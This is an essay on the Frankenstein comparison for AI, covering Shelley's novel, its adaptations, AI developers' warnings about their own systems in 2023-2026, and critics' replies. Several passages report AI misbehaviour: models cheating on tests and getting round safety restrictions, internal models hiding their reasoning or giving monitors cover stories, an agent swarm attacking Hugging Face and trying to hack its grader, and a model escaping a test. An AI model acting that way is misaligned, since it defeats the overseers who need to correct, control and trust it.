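# The Frankenstein comparison and AI developers' fears about their own systems

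## The novel and how its name became a label for dangerous inventions

The Frankenstein comparison likens people who build artificial intelligence (AI) to Victor Frankenstein, the student in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel *Frankenstein; Or, The Modern Prometheus* who brings a being to life and then dreads it. The comparison is common now because people at frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models (including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), have said publicly that their own systems could cause grave harm. Much of their worry concerns alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. They worry more about superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every field, because people might be unable to correct such a system if it were misaligned. The most extreme concern is existential risk, the risk of human extinction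 or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

Commentators use Shelley's story both to support AI developers' fears about their own systems and to dismiss them. The underlying question is whether a maker's fear is evidence of danger. The novel is more relevant to that question than its reputation suggests, because Victor, the maker, is afraid several times and for quite different reasons. Many people know the story only from films. In the book, Frankenstein is Victor's surname and the creature has no name.

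### What Victor fears, and when

Victor leaves Geneva to study natural philosophy, the older name for science, at the University of Ingolstadt. He discovers how to animate dead matter and spends nearly two years, alone and in secret, assembling a body about eight feet tall from materials he finds in charnel houses, dissecting rooms and slaughterhouses. He picks its features for their beauty. He expects gratitude: "A new species would bless me as its creator and source."

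One November night the creature opens a yellow eye, breathes and moves its limbs, and Victor runs from the room before it does anything else. "Breathless horror and disgust filled my heart," he recalls. The creature finds him in bed, mutters something and stretches out a hand, and he runs again. When he returns the next day and finds the apartment empty, he claps his hands for joy. Victor is reacting only to the creature's looks, which he had already seen, and he admits of the unfinished body that "he was ugly then". His fear is almost useless for predicting what the creature would do, because he would have felt it whatever the creature's temper.

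Victor's later fear has better grounds, but he keeps it to himself. Someone strangles his young brother William near Geneva. Victor glimpses the creature nearby and is immediately certain that it is the murderer. But the authorities have arrested Justine Moritz, a family servant, because a portrait William was wearing has turned up in her pocket. Victor considers speaking out but decides against it because he thinks he would sound insane and nobody could catch the creature anyway. He attends the trial but rushes out in agony when he sees from the judges' faces that they have made up their minds. The next morning he learns that they have condemned Justine, and she is executed. Afterwards he says, "I, not in deed, but in effect, was the true murderer."

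Victor was right about the killer, as the creature tells him when they meet on a glacier above Chamonix. Its account of how it came to kill is the centre of the book. It woke helpless and ignorant. From a hovel beside a cottage, it watched a family of poor exiles, the De Laceys, learned to speak and read by following their lives, and secretly gathered their firewood. When it finally introduced itself to the blind father, he was kind, but his son came in and beat it with a stick. It pulled a drowning girl from a river, and her companion shot it. It killed only after this. It seized William in the hope of raising him as a friend, heard the name Frankenstein, and strangled him, then slipped the portrait into Justine's dress. "I was benevolent and good; misery made me a fiend," it tells Victor. The reader has only the creature's word for most of this, and it wants something from Victor. Still,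 Victor, who has strong motives to disbelieve it, concedes "some justice in his argument".

The creature wants a female companion and promises to leave with her for South America. Victor agrees and sets up a laboratory on a remote island in Orkney. Partway through the work, he considers the consequences for other people, which he had not done the first time. The new being might prove "ten thousand times more malignant than her mate". She has promised nothing, and might refuse to keep a bargain made before she existed. The two might detest each other. If they did not, they would have children, and "a race of devils would be propagated upon the earth", perhaps endangering "the existence of the whole human race". He tears the half-made body to pieces while the creature watches through the window.

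This is a reasoned forecast, unlike Victor's revulsion at Ingolstadt, but readers never learn whether it was right because the companion never lives. Critics disagree about his destruction of her. *Monster of the Enlightenment*, an essay in Liberties (2026), calls it "a brave attempt to take personal responsibility". On WBUR's radio programme *What can 'Frankenstein' teach us about AI?*, Eileen Hunt, a political scientist at the University of Notre Dame, called it a "tyrannical and murderous act of cruelty", however well meant. She also likened Victor's reasoning to a standard thought experiment about superintelligence. Victor does misjudge the consequences of refusing. When the creature threatens to be with him on his wedding night, he assumes that he is the target, but it kills his friend Clerval and then his bride, Elizabeth.

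Victor pursues the creature into the Arctic, where Robert Walton, an explorer whose ship is trapped in ice, takes him aboard and writes down his story. Victor offers it as a warning and refuses to explain how he made the creature. Yet when the sailors ask to turn back, he shames them as cowards: "Be steady to your purposes, and firm as a rock." As he is dying, he says he does not find his past conduct "blameable". He urges Walton to avoid ambition, even in science, but then partly retracts this advice, saying that his own hopes were ruined, "yet another may succeed".

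### Overreach or abandonment

Readers have long disagreed about what Victor did wrong. On the overreach reading, his fault was making the creature at all. Supporters of this reading rely on his advice to Walton: "Learn from me", he says, "how dangerous is the acquirement of knowledge", and he adds that a man who takes his native town for the whole world is happier than one who aspires beyond his nature. This is a doubtful moral for the novel because Victor is a ruined man who does not hold to it consistently. Mary Shelley's husband, the poet Percy Shelley, wrote the 1818 preface in her voice and cautioned there against taking the hero's opinions for the author's.

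The abandonment reading faults Victor for deserting the creature. The evidence for it starts on the title page, where Shelley printed a complaint that Adam makes to God in *Paradise Lost*, John Milton's epic poem: "Did I request thee, Maker, from my clay / To mould me man?" On the glacier the creature tells Victor, "Do your duty towards me, and I will do mine", and Victor feels for the first time "what the duties of a creator towards his creature were". Physics Today's *The lessons of Frankenstein* (2018) quotes the historian of science Megan Halpern, who says the creature "was not dangerous until it was abandoned". Renee Anderson, reviewing an annotated edition of the novel for Lawfare, an online publication on law and security, compares Victor with the Prometheus of Shelley's subtitle. In the Greek myth Prometheus made human beings, stole fire for them because they were cold, and suffered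 for it, whereas Victor gives nothing to the living being he makes.

According to Physics Today, the biologist Kevin Esvelt thinks Victor's error was working outside any community of scientists who could have assessed the risks, a view that fits neither reading exactly. The plot at least partly supports him, because Victor tells nobody about the experiment until it is too late.

When Shelley revised the book in 1831, she gave Victor less control over his actions. The literary scholar Anne Mellor (1988) argues in *Revising Frankenstein* that the Victor of 1818 was free to drop his research, care for the creature or protect Elizabeth. By 1831 Shelley had lost her husband and two more of her children, and had come to believe that fate governs human lives. In the revised edition, Victor says that "Destiny was too potent". He still deserts the creature, but in Mellor's view his only error in this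 version is deciding to construct a human being.

Other changes point the same way. The study guide *More on some differences between the texts of 1818 and 1831*, from Crossref-it.info, notes that the lines from Milton disappeared from the title page. *Frankenstein 1818 and 1831* (2018), a list of the alterations, includes a new exchange in which Walton says the knowledge he seeks is well worth one man's life, and Victor groans, "Do you share my madness?" The list also reprints Shelley's new introduction, where she describes the waking dream from which the book grew. She writes that any human attempt to mock the Creator's mechanism would be "supremely frightful", and says of the man who managed it, "His success would terrify the artist." He runs away, hoping that the thing will die if he leaves it alone. Shelley insisted in the introduction that she had "changed no portion of the story",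 a claim Mellor calls "a defensive lie".

The 1818 edition leans towards abandonment and the 1831 edition towards overreach, but each has plenty to support the other reading. Anderson more or less ties each reading to one edition, yet Victor's speech about dangerous knowledge was already in the 1818 text. In 1831 Shelley kept the creature's claim that misery made it a fiend, and she added a passage about Victor's parents and "what they owed towards the being to which they had given life", which Mellor reads as a striking contrast with his neglect of the creature. Anderson also treats the 1831 creature as evil by nature, but Mellor finds only a hint of this, in Victor's own words. The fatalism added in 1831 fits poorly with a warning against pride, because a man driven by destiny is hard to blame for overreaching. Present-day columnists draw on both readings, and the choice matters because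 the overreach reading implies that makers should stop, while the abandonment reading implies that they should stay and look after what they have made.

### What stage and film did to the story

At first, few people encountered the story as a book. The 1818 edition ran to five hundred copies, and theatre made the story popular, according to The New York Review of Books. Shelley published the novel anonymously, and many readers assumed the author was a man, as the University of Oxford's *Frankenstein by Mary Shelley* records. Crossref-it.info's *Frankenstein Contents* lists two plays from the summer of 1823, Richard Brinsley Peake's *Presumption; or, The Fate of Frankenstein* and H. M. Milner's *Frankenstein; or, The Demon of Switzerland*. Peake's title already presents Victor's work as overreach, eight years before Shelley's own revision of the novel. Peake also made the creature mute, an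 important change because the creature makes most of the case against Victor in the novel.

James Whale's 1931 film, with Boris Karloff as another speechless creature, introduced a cause for the violence that is not in Shelley's novel. The maker's assistant goes to steal a brain from a medical school, drops the healthy one and brings back a criminal's. The creature is therefore dangerous from the start because of a bad part, and the implied remedy is better quality control. The assistant still torments the creature with a torch, but viewers no longer need ill-treatment to explain the killing. The critic Scott Collura, on WBUR, mentioned an interpretation in which Whale, a veteran of the First World War, was thinking of the engineers who had built weapons without considering what they would do to people.

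Guillermo del Toro's version, released in October 2025, goes to the other extreme. Del Toro said in an interview replayed by WBUR that he wanted Victor's arrogance to be "similar in some ways to the tech bros", a man creating "without considering the consequences". He gave Victor an abusive father and a rich backer, a war profiteer who hopes to escape death. According to Liberties, he also removed the creature's many murders and made Victor answerable for its crimes, which turned a hard moral problem into a contest of good guys and bad guys. Collura thought the film fairly faithful to the book, while Liberties found that it departed from the novel on every plot point that matters. Liberties has the better case, because Shelley's creature frames an innocent woman and kills a child, and a reader who pities it has to do so knowing that. Del Toro's audience can side with the creature without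 having to reckon with such crimes. Someone who takes the story from Whale will therefore use the name to mean a defective product, while someone who takes it from del Toro will mean a guilty manufacturer.

### From title to label

People soon invoked the novel without regard to its plot. In 1824 the British foreign secretary George Canning, arguing in the House of Commons against the immediate emancipation of enslaved people in the West Indies, compared a freed slave to the creature of a recent romance, a being with a man's strength but no developed reason. He used only the image of a powerful being let loose and left out the question of who had wronged whom, a convenient omission in a debate about slavery.

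Later users have mostly applied the name to science. In 1976, when Harvard proposed a laboratory for recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, the mayor of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked whether this was the answer to Dr Frankenstein's dream. Paul Lewis, a professor of English in Boston, used the best-known coinage, "Frankenfood", in a 1992 letter to the *New York Times*, after American regulators had decided not to require special review of most genetically engineered crops. If companies wanted to sell such food, he joked, perhaps the villagers should light their torches and head for the castle. That image comes from the films, as Victor works in rented student rooms in Shelley's novel. The word spread, and "Franken-" became a prefix for any product people distrusted. It implies that the product is unnatural and that its makers will regret it, without specifying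 how the harm would happen, which makes it easy to use and hard to refute. People also began using the name for the creature instead of its maker, a mistake that Physics Today describes as puzzlingly persistent after more than 130 depictions and adaptations in the twentieth century alone.

Isaac Asimov, the American biochemist and science-fiction writer, used the term "Frankenstein complex" for the attitude behind the label, the expectation that artificial beings will turn on their makers. In his robot stories, manufacturers have to work around this popular prejudice, and it is one reason people on his future Earth keep robots out of daily life. He objected to it partly out of boredom, since the magazines of his youth had repeatedly printed the plot of the robot that destroys its creator. He also argued in *The Rest of the Robots* (1964) that knowledge has its dangers, but that retreating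 from it is the wrong response. Just as people put hilts on knives and insulation on electric wires, he wrote, an engineer who built a robot would design it with safeguards. His own safeguards were the Three Laws of Robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human being, require it to obey orders, and let it protect itself only where the first two laws allow.

Asimov was right that people who make a dangerous tool will not necessarily leave it dangerous. But his reply assumes that they know how to install the safeguard and can tell whether it works. Many of his own plots depend on robots that follow the Three Laws exactly and still do something their makers did not foresee.

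## What AI developers have said about the danger of their own systems

In 1960, four years before Asimov wrote about hilts and insulation, the American mathematician Norbert Wiener explained in the journal *Science* why such safeguards might fail. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He wrote that machines can act faster than people can follow, so an operator may notice a mistake too late to stop it. People therefore have to be sure beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". One of his examples was a program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel of IBM, at draughts. Samuel, who was less alarmed than Wiener, replied in *Science* later that year that a machine "does not possess a will" and that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in.

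By 2023 some leading AI developers had come to agree with Wiener. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI, left Google that May to speak freely about the danger. He told the *New York Times* that part of him regretted his life's work, and that he no longer thought it would take 30 to 50 years for machines to become smarter than people. He also said that Google had acted responsibly. In late 2024 he estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction within thirty years.

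At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement whose signatories declared that the world should make it "a global priority" to lower the chance of human extinction from AI, as it does with the dangers of pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton and the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) and Anthropic (Dario Amodei). The statement contained no probability, date or policy, so people who disagreed about all of these could sign it. OpenAI was more explicit in July, when it announced a new alignment team and wrote that superintelligence could lead to "human extinction" and that the company had no solution for controlling such a system.

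### Four kinds of statement

How much outsiders can learn from a warning depends partly on what the speaker can know and is accountable for. A chief executive writing an essay mixes personal belief with company policy and usually asks governments for something. A serving researcher who gives a probability knows the work first-hand, but the number is a private judgement that commits nobody else. A researcher who resigns no longer has to protect the employer and can report what colleagues say in private, though outsiders have to trust the report. A formal company document, such as OpenAI's 2023 announcement or the risk report Anthropic published in redacted form in August 2026, commits the company. Managers and lawyers usually weigh the wording, which tends to hide disagreement among the staff.

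### From the January essay to the July letter

Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 38-page essay, on 26 January 2026. Axios, in *Behind the Curtain* (2026), described it as a warning of civilisation-level damage unless people intervene quickly and intelligently. Amodei asks the reader to imagine that 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appear somewhere in the world in about 2027. He then lists what a national security adviser should worry about. The newcomers might have hostile aims of their own. Terrorists might use them to cause destruction, and a dictator or company might use them to seize power. Even if they were peaceful, they might cause mass unemployment, and the speed of change might destabilise society in other ways.

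Amodei's worry about hostile aims is the only one that resembles Victor's fear of his creature. He argues that developers cannot reliably predict how their models will behave, that some of the odd behaviours will be persistent and destructive, and that such a fault in a powerful enough system could threaten humanity. This is a weaker claim than the argument that an AI system trained on a wide range of tasks will inevitably learn to seek power because power helps with almost any task. He thinks people who make that argument have mistaken a vague argument about incentives for a proof. He calls the danger a real risk with "a measurable probability of happening" but does not give a figure, and he says the odds of overcoming the risks are good. He asks governments only for limited rules and says that anything much stronger would need better evidence of "imminent, concrete danger".

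In June, in his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that political institutions were moving far too slowly for the technology. The next month, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), employees of several frontier developers asked the American government for a way to pace AI. Stan (2026) reported 1,134 signatories, and the total later reached 1,171. They included Amodei; Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI; and Anca Dragan, a vice-president for AI safety at Google.

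The signatories worried that companies might soon automate AI research itself, and that progress might then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, so they asked the United States to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools for everyone to slow down together. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The 2026 letter did not mention extinction, which the 2023 sentence had named without making any specific request.

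Some signatories of the joint letter believed much more than its shared text. In a personal comment beneath it, Leo Gao of OpenAI described "a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and compared it to a runaway nuclear chain reaction. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate without waiting for the government. Readers can tell from a joint letter how many insiders accept a minimum position, but not how many share Gao's view.

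### A resignation and a probability

On 8 September, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced in seven posts on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had worked there and at OpenAI on pretraining, when a model learns from large amounts of text. *The Men Who Will Destroy Humanity* (Osterhout, 2026) reproduces the first post, in which Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". He expected systems that could "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources", according to the Associated Press report *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

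Coxon's most quoted claim in the thread was that people who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that executives who sound measured in the press admit to fear in private. He did not offer a probability. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, rejects the idea that people might be extinct by 2030 but still values Coxon as a witness (Marcus, 2026). He distinguishes the thinking common at the two companies, which Coxon was in a position to report, from matters outside Coxon's expertise. This distinction is sensible because the thread is good evidence that many of Coxon's colleagues are afraid, but much weaker evidence that their fear is justified.

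Coxon's complaint was also narrower than the headlines implied. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, explains that he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate to the competitive pressure, but did not call it fake. He believed that researchers can see the hazard and continue because they expect a rival to go faster if they stop. He also objected to private companies making this decision by themselves. In a post quoted by the blogger paddo (2026) in *I Agree With Jacob*, he wrote that the final push towards superintelligence "should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all*, criticised him for failing to explain what anyone should do. Coxon had suggested one measure, "a temporary ban on improving model capabilities", but did not work out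 how it would operate.

Within 90 minutes of Coxon's first post, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He personally put the chance of this happening within the next decade above 10 per cent. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that the company was not clearly on track to solve it.

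Hubinger's number drew most of the attention, but his statement that there is no plan is more informative. He gave only a lower bound for the number and did not explain how he had reached it. Hinton's similar figure covered three decades, while Hubinger's covers the "next decade", which runs to about 2036 and which paddo inaccurately summarises as "this decade". Although Hubinger could easily be wrong about the odds of extinction in that period, he leads the work he is describing when he writes that there is no plan, so he is very unlikely to be wrong about that.

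Other insiders supported Coxon. Two more Anthropic researchers, Samuel Marks and Joe Benton, called his account "broadly accurate", and Pachocki wrote that the moment called for "extreme caution". Researchers who spoke to NPR for Huo's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) also thought that companies were racing while safety fell behind. Anthropic's official comment to CBS, as paddo reports it, mentioned "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry". A company can have better safeguards than its rivals and still not know how to align a superintelligence, so the comment is consistent with what Hubinger said, but it did not mention the alignment problem.

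Several safety researchers had already resigned with similar warnings, but far fewer people had noticed. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026. Leike went on to join Anthropic, another frontier developer, and signed the July letter, whereas Coxon, according to Stanciuc, said he was leaving the industry altogether.

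### The chief executives ask for limits

Amodei published his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), four days after Coxon's thread. He wrote that companies must slow down how fast they improve their models, and that two developments had convinced him. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. He thought it had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being asked to. Amodei does not mention the condition he had set in January, but he appears to have decided that the evidence now met it.

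Amodei's main fear in this essay is far less severe than extinction. He wrote that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm with similar faults might be able to take over "the entire internet" with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Of all the developers' warnings in 2026, this comes closest to a testable forecast, because it includes a mechanism, a period and a rough cost. But Amodei predicted only what a swarm might be able to do, so a year without such an attack would not prove him wrong.

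Amodei proposed three steps. First, each frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei said that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

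He also said he had seen little sense in earlier proposals for a pause because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. Slowing down to study those early models, he argued, would have been like investigating human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. By 2026 he thought the models were worth studying and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

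Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Coxon within hours, according to Osterhout. The next day Amodei told CNN, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him." Paddo replies that the two men agree on little besides the danger. Coxon had left because Anthropic's leaders believe that nobody else will act responsibly, so they must build the technology themselves. In paddo's view, Amodei simply restated that belief. This criticism is largely fair, but paddo's claim that Amodei's agreement "changed nothing" turned out to be too harsh, because Anthropic had started working with embedded evaluators by the end of November.

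On 23 September the company heads addressed the United Nations Security Council. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities* listed the speakers as Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face. They warned that people might lose control of AI systems and that the systems might fall into the wrong hands, ABC News reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). Altman and Amodei told the council that companies could not regulate themselves and governments had to intervene, according to Swartz (2026) in *AI CEOs Warn UN Security Council of Humanity-Level Risks, Urge Global Standards*. President Trump has rejected such regulation and called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX".

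OpenAI's actions went further than its chief executive's speech. Its spokeswoman said that month that it had paused training of its most advanced models, and company representatives said they had discussed a pause in development with Anthropic and Google. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press analysis carried by ABC News, reports both statements and raises the question of what the companies stood to gain.

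### Unreleased models and the argument over a remedy

Until November, most of the warnings concerned systems that nobody had yet built. On the 24th, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies could safely release models they had already built. *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) summarises the Axios report, which drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. These people described two technical problems. First, developers now improve models largely by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models find more ways to earn the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting round their own safety restrictions. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning that models write out as they work, but the most advanced internal models sometimes hide that reasoning or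 produce a cover story for the people monitoring them.

Some of these employees thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Because the sources were anonymous and "many" could mean almost any share of the staff, the report does not show how common either view is. It does show that some insiders now fear behaviour they say they have seen in tests. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that keeping a model internal does not by itself make it safe. If so, withholding a dangerous model from the public is only a partial remedy, and a company also has to decide whether to train it.

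OpenAI's spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson told Axios that the hardest safety work was still ahead, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and some control over the general pace of frontier development. He also disclosed that Anthropic had delayed a training run. Lotz (2026) led with the delay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. But Amodei considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states might build AI first and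 that the benefits are large, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, but he did not say what would persuade it.

Coxon's temporary ban and Amodei's slower pace are therefore very different policies that rest on similar fears. The main reason for the difference is disagreement about how long alignment will take. Amodei thinks that good choices can make the risks "very small". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that he asserts this more than he argues for it. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects that getting the risk so low would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China (*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, 2026). He therefore wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the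 time to negotiate an international deal. A pause would give up valuable progress for little extra safety if Amodei is right about the difficulty, but the year or two he hopes to gain would be far too short if Lifland is right. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic has no plan for superintelligence somewhat supports Lifland's view, since it is hard to be confident about how long a task will take before anyone knows how to do it.

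### Builders who reject the alarm

Yann LeCun is the best-known AI developer who thinks these fears are mistaken. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and led AI research at Meta for years before leaving around the end of 2025 to start his own company. In October 2024 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that talk of AI threatening humanity's existence was "complete B.S." Like Samuel in 1960, he denies that intelligence gives a machine a will of its own. He argues that people want to dominate one another because evolution shaped them as a social species, and that engineers have no reason to build that desire into a machine.

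LeCun has also argued that language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence because they lack a working understanding of the physical world and cannot plan properly. In May 2024, when Leike resigned from OpenAI, LeCun wrote that researchers needed a hint of a design for something smarter than a house cat before worrying about how to control superintelligence. He compared such worries to demanding safety rules for jet airliners in 1925. Engineers made aircraft safe gradually, as they built them, and he expects AI to become safe in the same way.

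Part of this case has become less convincing. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven for more than 150 years. LeCun could reply that a system can prove theorems and still understand less about the physical world than a cat does, but a system does not need that understanding to break into computers. His argument about the will to dominate is stronger because it does not depend on how capable the models are. It is a good answer to people who picture AI as a rebellious servant, but a weaker one to Amodei, who worries about systems that do harm in pursuit of goals their training gave them. By his account, the agents that attacked Hugging Face also tried to hack the program that graded their performance, which did not require any wish to rule.

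The comparison with aircraft holds only if early failures are small enough to learn from. LeCun assumes that they will be. Wiener warned that the operators of a fast enough machine might not have time to learn, and the developers who favour slowing down are trying to give them that time.

Other critics inside the field accept that AI is dangerous but think the public has heard about the wrong danger. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who has trained open language models, writes in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026) that some of the most extreme views, which give mass extinction a moderate probability, reached ordinary people because "fear sells". He has a point, since the letter that more than a thousand employees signed about losing control of AI did not mention extinction, and Hubinger's figure was one man's estimate. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics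 team, told the Associated Press that talk of existential risk was again drawing attention away from existing harms, and noted that armed forces are using AI systems to kill people now.

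## How the comparison is used: warning, blame, dismissal and diversion

Other commentators use Frankenstein to make Shoker's complaint that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. Some use the story to warn developers to stop, some to blame them for neglecting what they have made, and some to dismiss the fear as an old tale. The comparison was common in the autumn of 2026. In Time magazine, for instance, Luzzi (2026) argued in *AI's Frankenstein Moment* that the novel can help people understand and address AI. People who agree might still want to halt AI, regulate it, worry less about it or take it away from its owners, depending on which part of the story they think matters.

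### Warning

The simplest argument is that AI developers should stop, or at least slow down, before their fears come true. It rests on the premises that people who build AI are afraid of it, as Victor was afraid of his creature, and that events proved Victor right.

In *We Know Better*, Raza argues that the champions of AI feel Victor's urge to create something like a human being but superior, and that "the right thing to do would be to pause" and think about guardrails. Raza does not expect them to pause, because the money, the rivalry between nations and the fascination of the work are too strong. Raza adds that people today, unlike Victor, do not have the excuse of ignorance.

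Other writers start from particular events. In a newsletter, Sinton describes how Anthropic's Mythos model surprised its creators during testing by escaping from the laboratory and breaching an outside target's defences. He compares this with Shelley's novel and reads Amodei's warnings as a "red flag" from someone clever enough to see how unpredictable his creation is. After regulators and banks raised the alarm about the same model, Richardson suggested in *Mythos AI risks online security* that AI could be the Frankenstein monster Anthropic had built.

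The comparison can also express distrust of the people giving the warning. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training new AI systems, whose signatories included Elon Musk. In *FrankenTech*, the economic historian Skidelsky (2023) linked the letter to Shelley's tale and asked whether "our contemporary Victor Frankensteins" were sincere about slowing down or "merely jockeying for position".

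The warning's second premise is weak. Victor's creature kills people because Shelley wrote the book that way, so the novel is no evidence of what a machine will do. Raza's claim that "we know exactly what happens when a creator loses control" is true only of creators in stories. Even in the novel, only some of Victor's fears come true.

That leaves the first premise, the developers' own fear, and whatever they have seen that explains it. This is why Sinton's version holds up better than Raza's. A model that breaks out of a test would be just as worrying if Shelley had never written Frankenstein. Removing the comparison would make the warning less vivid but would not weaken the evidence for it. The danger alone does not settle whether to stop. That also depends on what would be lost by stopping and on whether rivals would stop too, which is roughly what Amodei and Lifland disagree about.

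### Blame

Many of the writers who have gone back to the book argue that Victor's fault was abandoning the creature. They see AI developers as now being in his position, and conclude that developers must stay with what they have built and take responsibility for it.

Webster (2026), in *AI Has a Frankenstein Dilemma*, reminds readers that the book is about the scientist, who looks at what he has made and walks out of the laboratory. She wonders why AI's creators are asking Washington to write rules for their laboratories, and why their plan benefits the companies that are already ahead. The Swiss commentator Zehnder (2026) wrote *#Verantwortungslücke 5* ("responsibility gap") after the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks the story is mainly about Victor evading his responsibility, and that the AI world is now at exactly that point.

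Some writers spread the blame more widely. Patricca (2026) writes in *Time to rein in our Frankenstein monster* that "We are Victor now". The historian of science Surekha Davies, in her newsletter Strange and Wondrous, finds that del Toro's film shifts some of the responsibility onto "the rest of us". Physics World describes reading the novel as a tale about the creator and the creation as a familiar error, and cites a 2014 article in which two scholars imagined Victor submitting his research to an ethics board.

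The novel gives some support to this wider view, in which everybody is Victor, since strangers beat and shoot the creature. The view is not much use as a guide to AI, though, because it makes nobody in particular responsible for acting. A handful of companies decide when to train and release a model, and a reader of the *Windy City Times* has no part in those decisions.

The most practical version of the comparison comes from *Can AI developers avoid Frankenstein's fateful mistake?*, a *Los Angeles Times* op-ed by Dov Greenbaum, a law professor at Reichman University in Israel, and Mark Gerstein, who teaches biomedical informatics at Yale. Greenbaum and Gerstein (2025) write that "the fork in the road comes after creation, not before". Their examples of neglect are mundane. A California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 for a brief in which AI had made up 21 of the 23 cases cited. A court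 in Georgia threw out a divorce ruling after finding that 11 of 15 citations were made up.

Greenbaum and Gerstein want governments to regulate AI rather like medicines, because drug companies can't predict every effect of their products either. Developers would have to document where their training data came from and test their systems for bias. Before release, systems for law, medicine or finance would go through structured trials to establish their error rates. After release, companies would keep watching for harm, and regulators could order warnings, restrictions or withdrawal. The requirements would become stricter only as a system showed more harm, to spare small firms the paperwork that Greenbaum and Gerstein think burdens them under the European Union's AI Act.

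Their model case is Vioxx, an arthritis drug. Monitoring after approval revealed that it doubled the risk of heart attacks, and they credit this monitoring with preventing tens of thousands of deaths. But doctors prescribed Vioxx to more than 80 million patients, so the case also shows how many people can be put at risk before harm is demonstrated. Waiting is tolerable with invented citations, because a court can vacate a ruling that relied on them. It is much less tolerable when a system can do damage before its release. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule about what may go on the market would not have stopped them.

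The theory behind the blame argument is older than today's AI. The last chapter of *Autonomous Technology*, by the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977), is called "Frankenstein's Problem". Winner thought the novel was about things that people create "but not in a context of sufficient care". Victor puts his energy into making something powerful and then into forgetting it, and Winner believed that whole societies do the same. Technology becomes a "license to forget" because people usually want a device so that they can stop thinking about how it works.

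Winner makes the creature gentler than Shelley did. He writes that it "unintentionally" caused the death of a young boy, whereas in the novel it murders William and frames Justine. His argument can still hold, since neglect may produce a murderer, but a creature that kills deliberately is harder to simply welcome back.

The French sociologist of science Bruno Latour reached a similar reading from environmental politics. In *Love Your Monsters*, Latour (2012) argues that Victor's crime was that he "abandoned the creature to itself", not that he invented it. He says people should care for their technologies as they do for their children. Because unwanted consequences are a normal part of any action, he argues, whoever starts something has to follow its consequences through. Latour (2015) later explained that two environmental thinkers had taken the piece from his long, favourable review of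 their book and given it its title.

Latour applies this to the precautionary principle, the rule that governments may act against a risk before scientists are certain of it. He takes the principle to mean that innovators may go ahead but must stay involved with the consequences, whereas many of its supporters and critics take it to mean that nobody should introduce a technology without proof that it is harmless.

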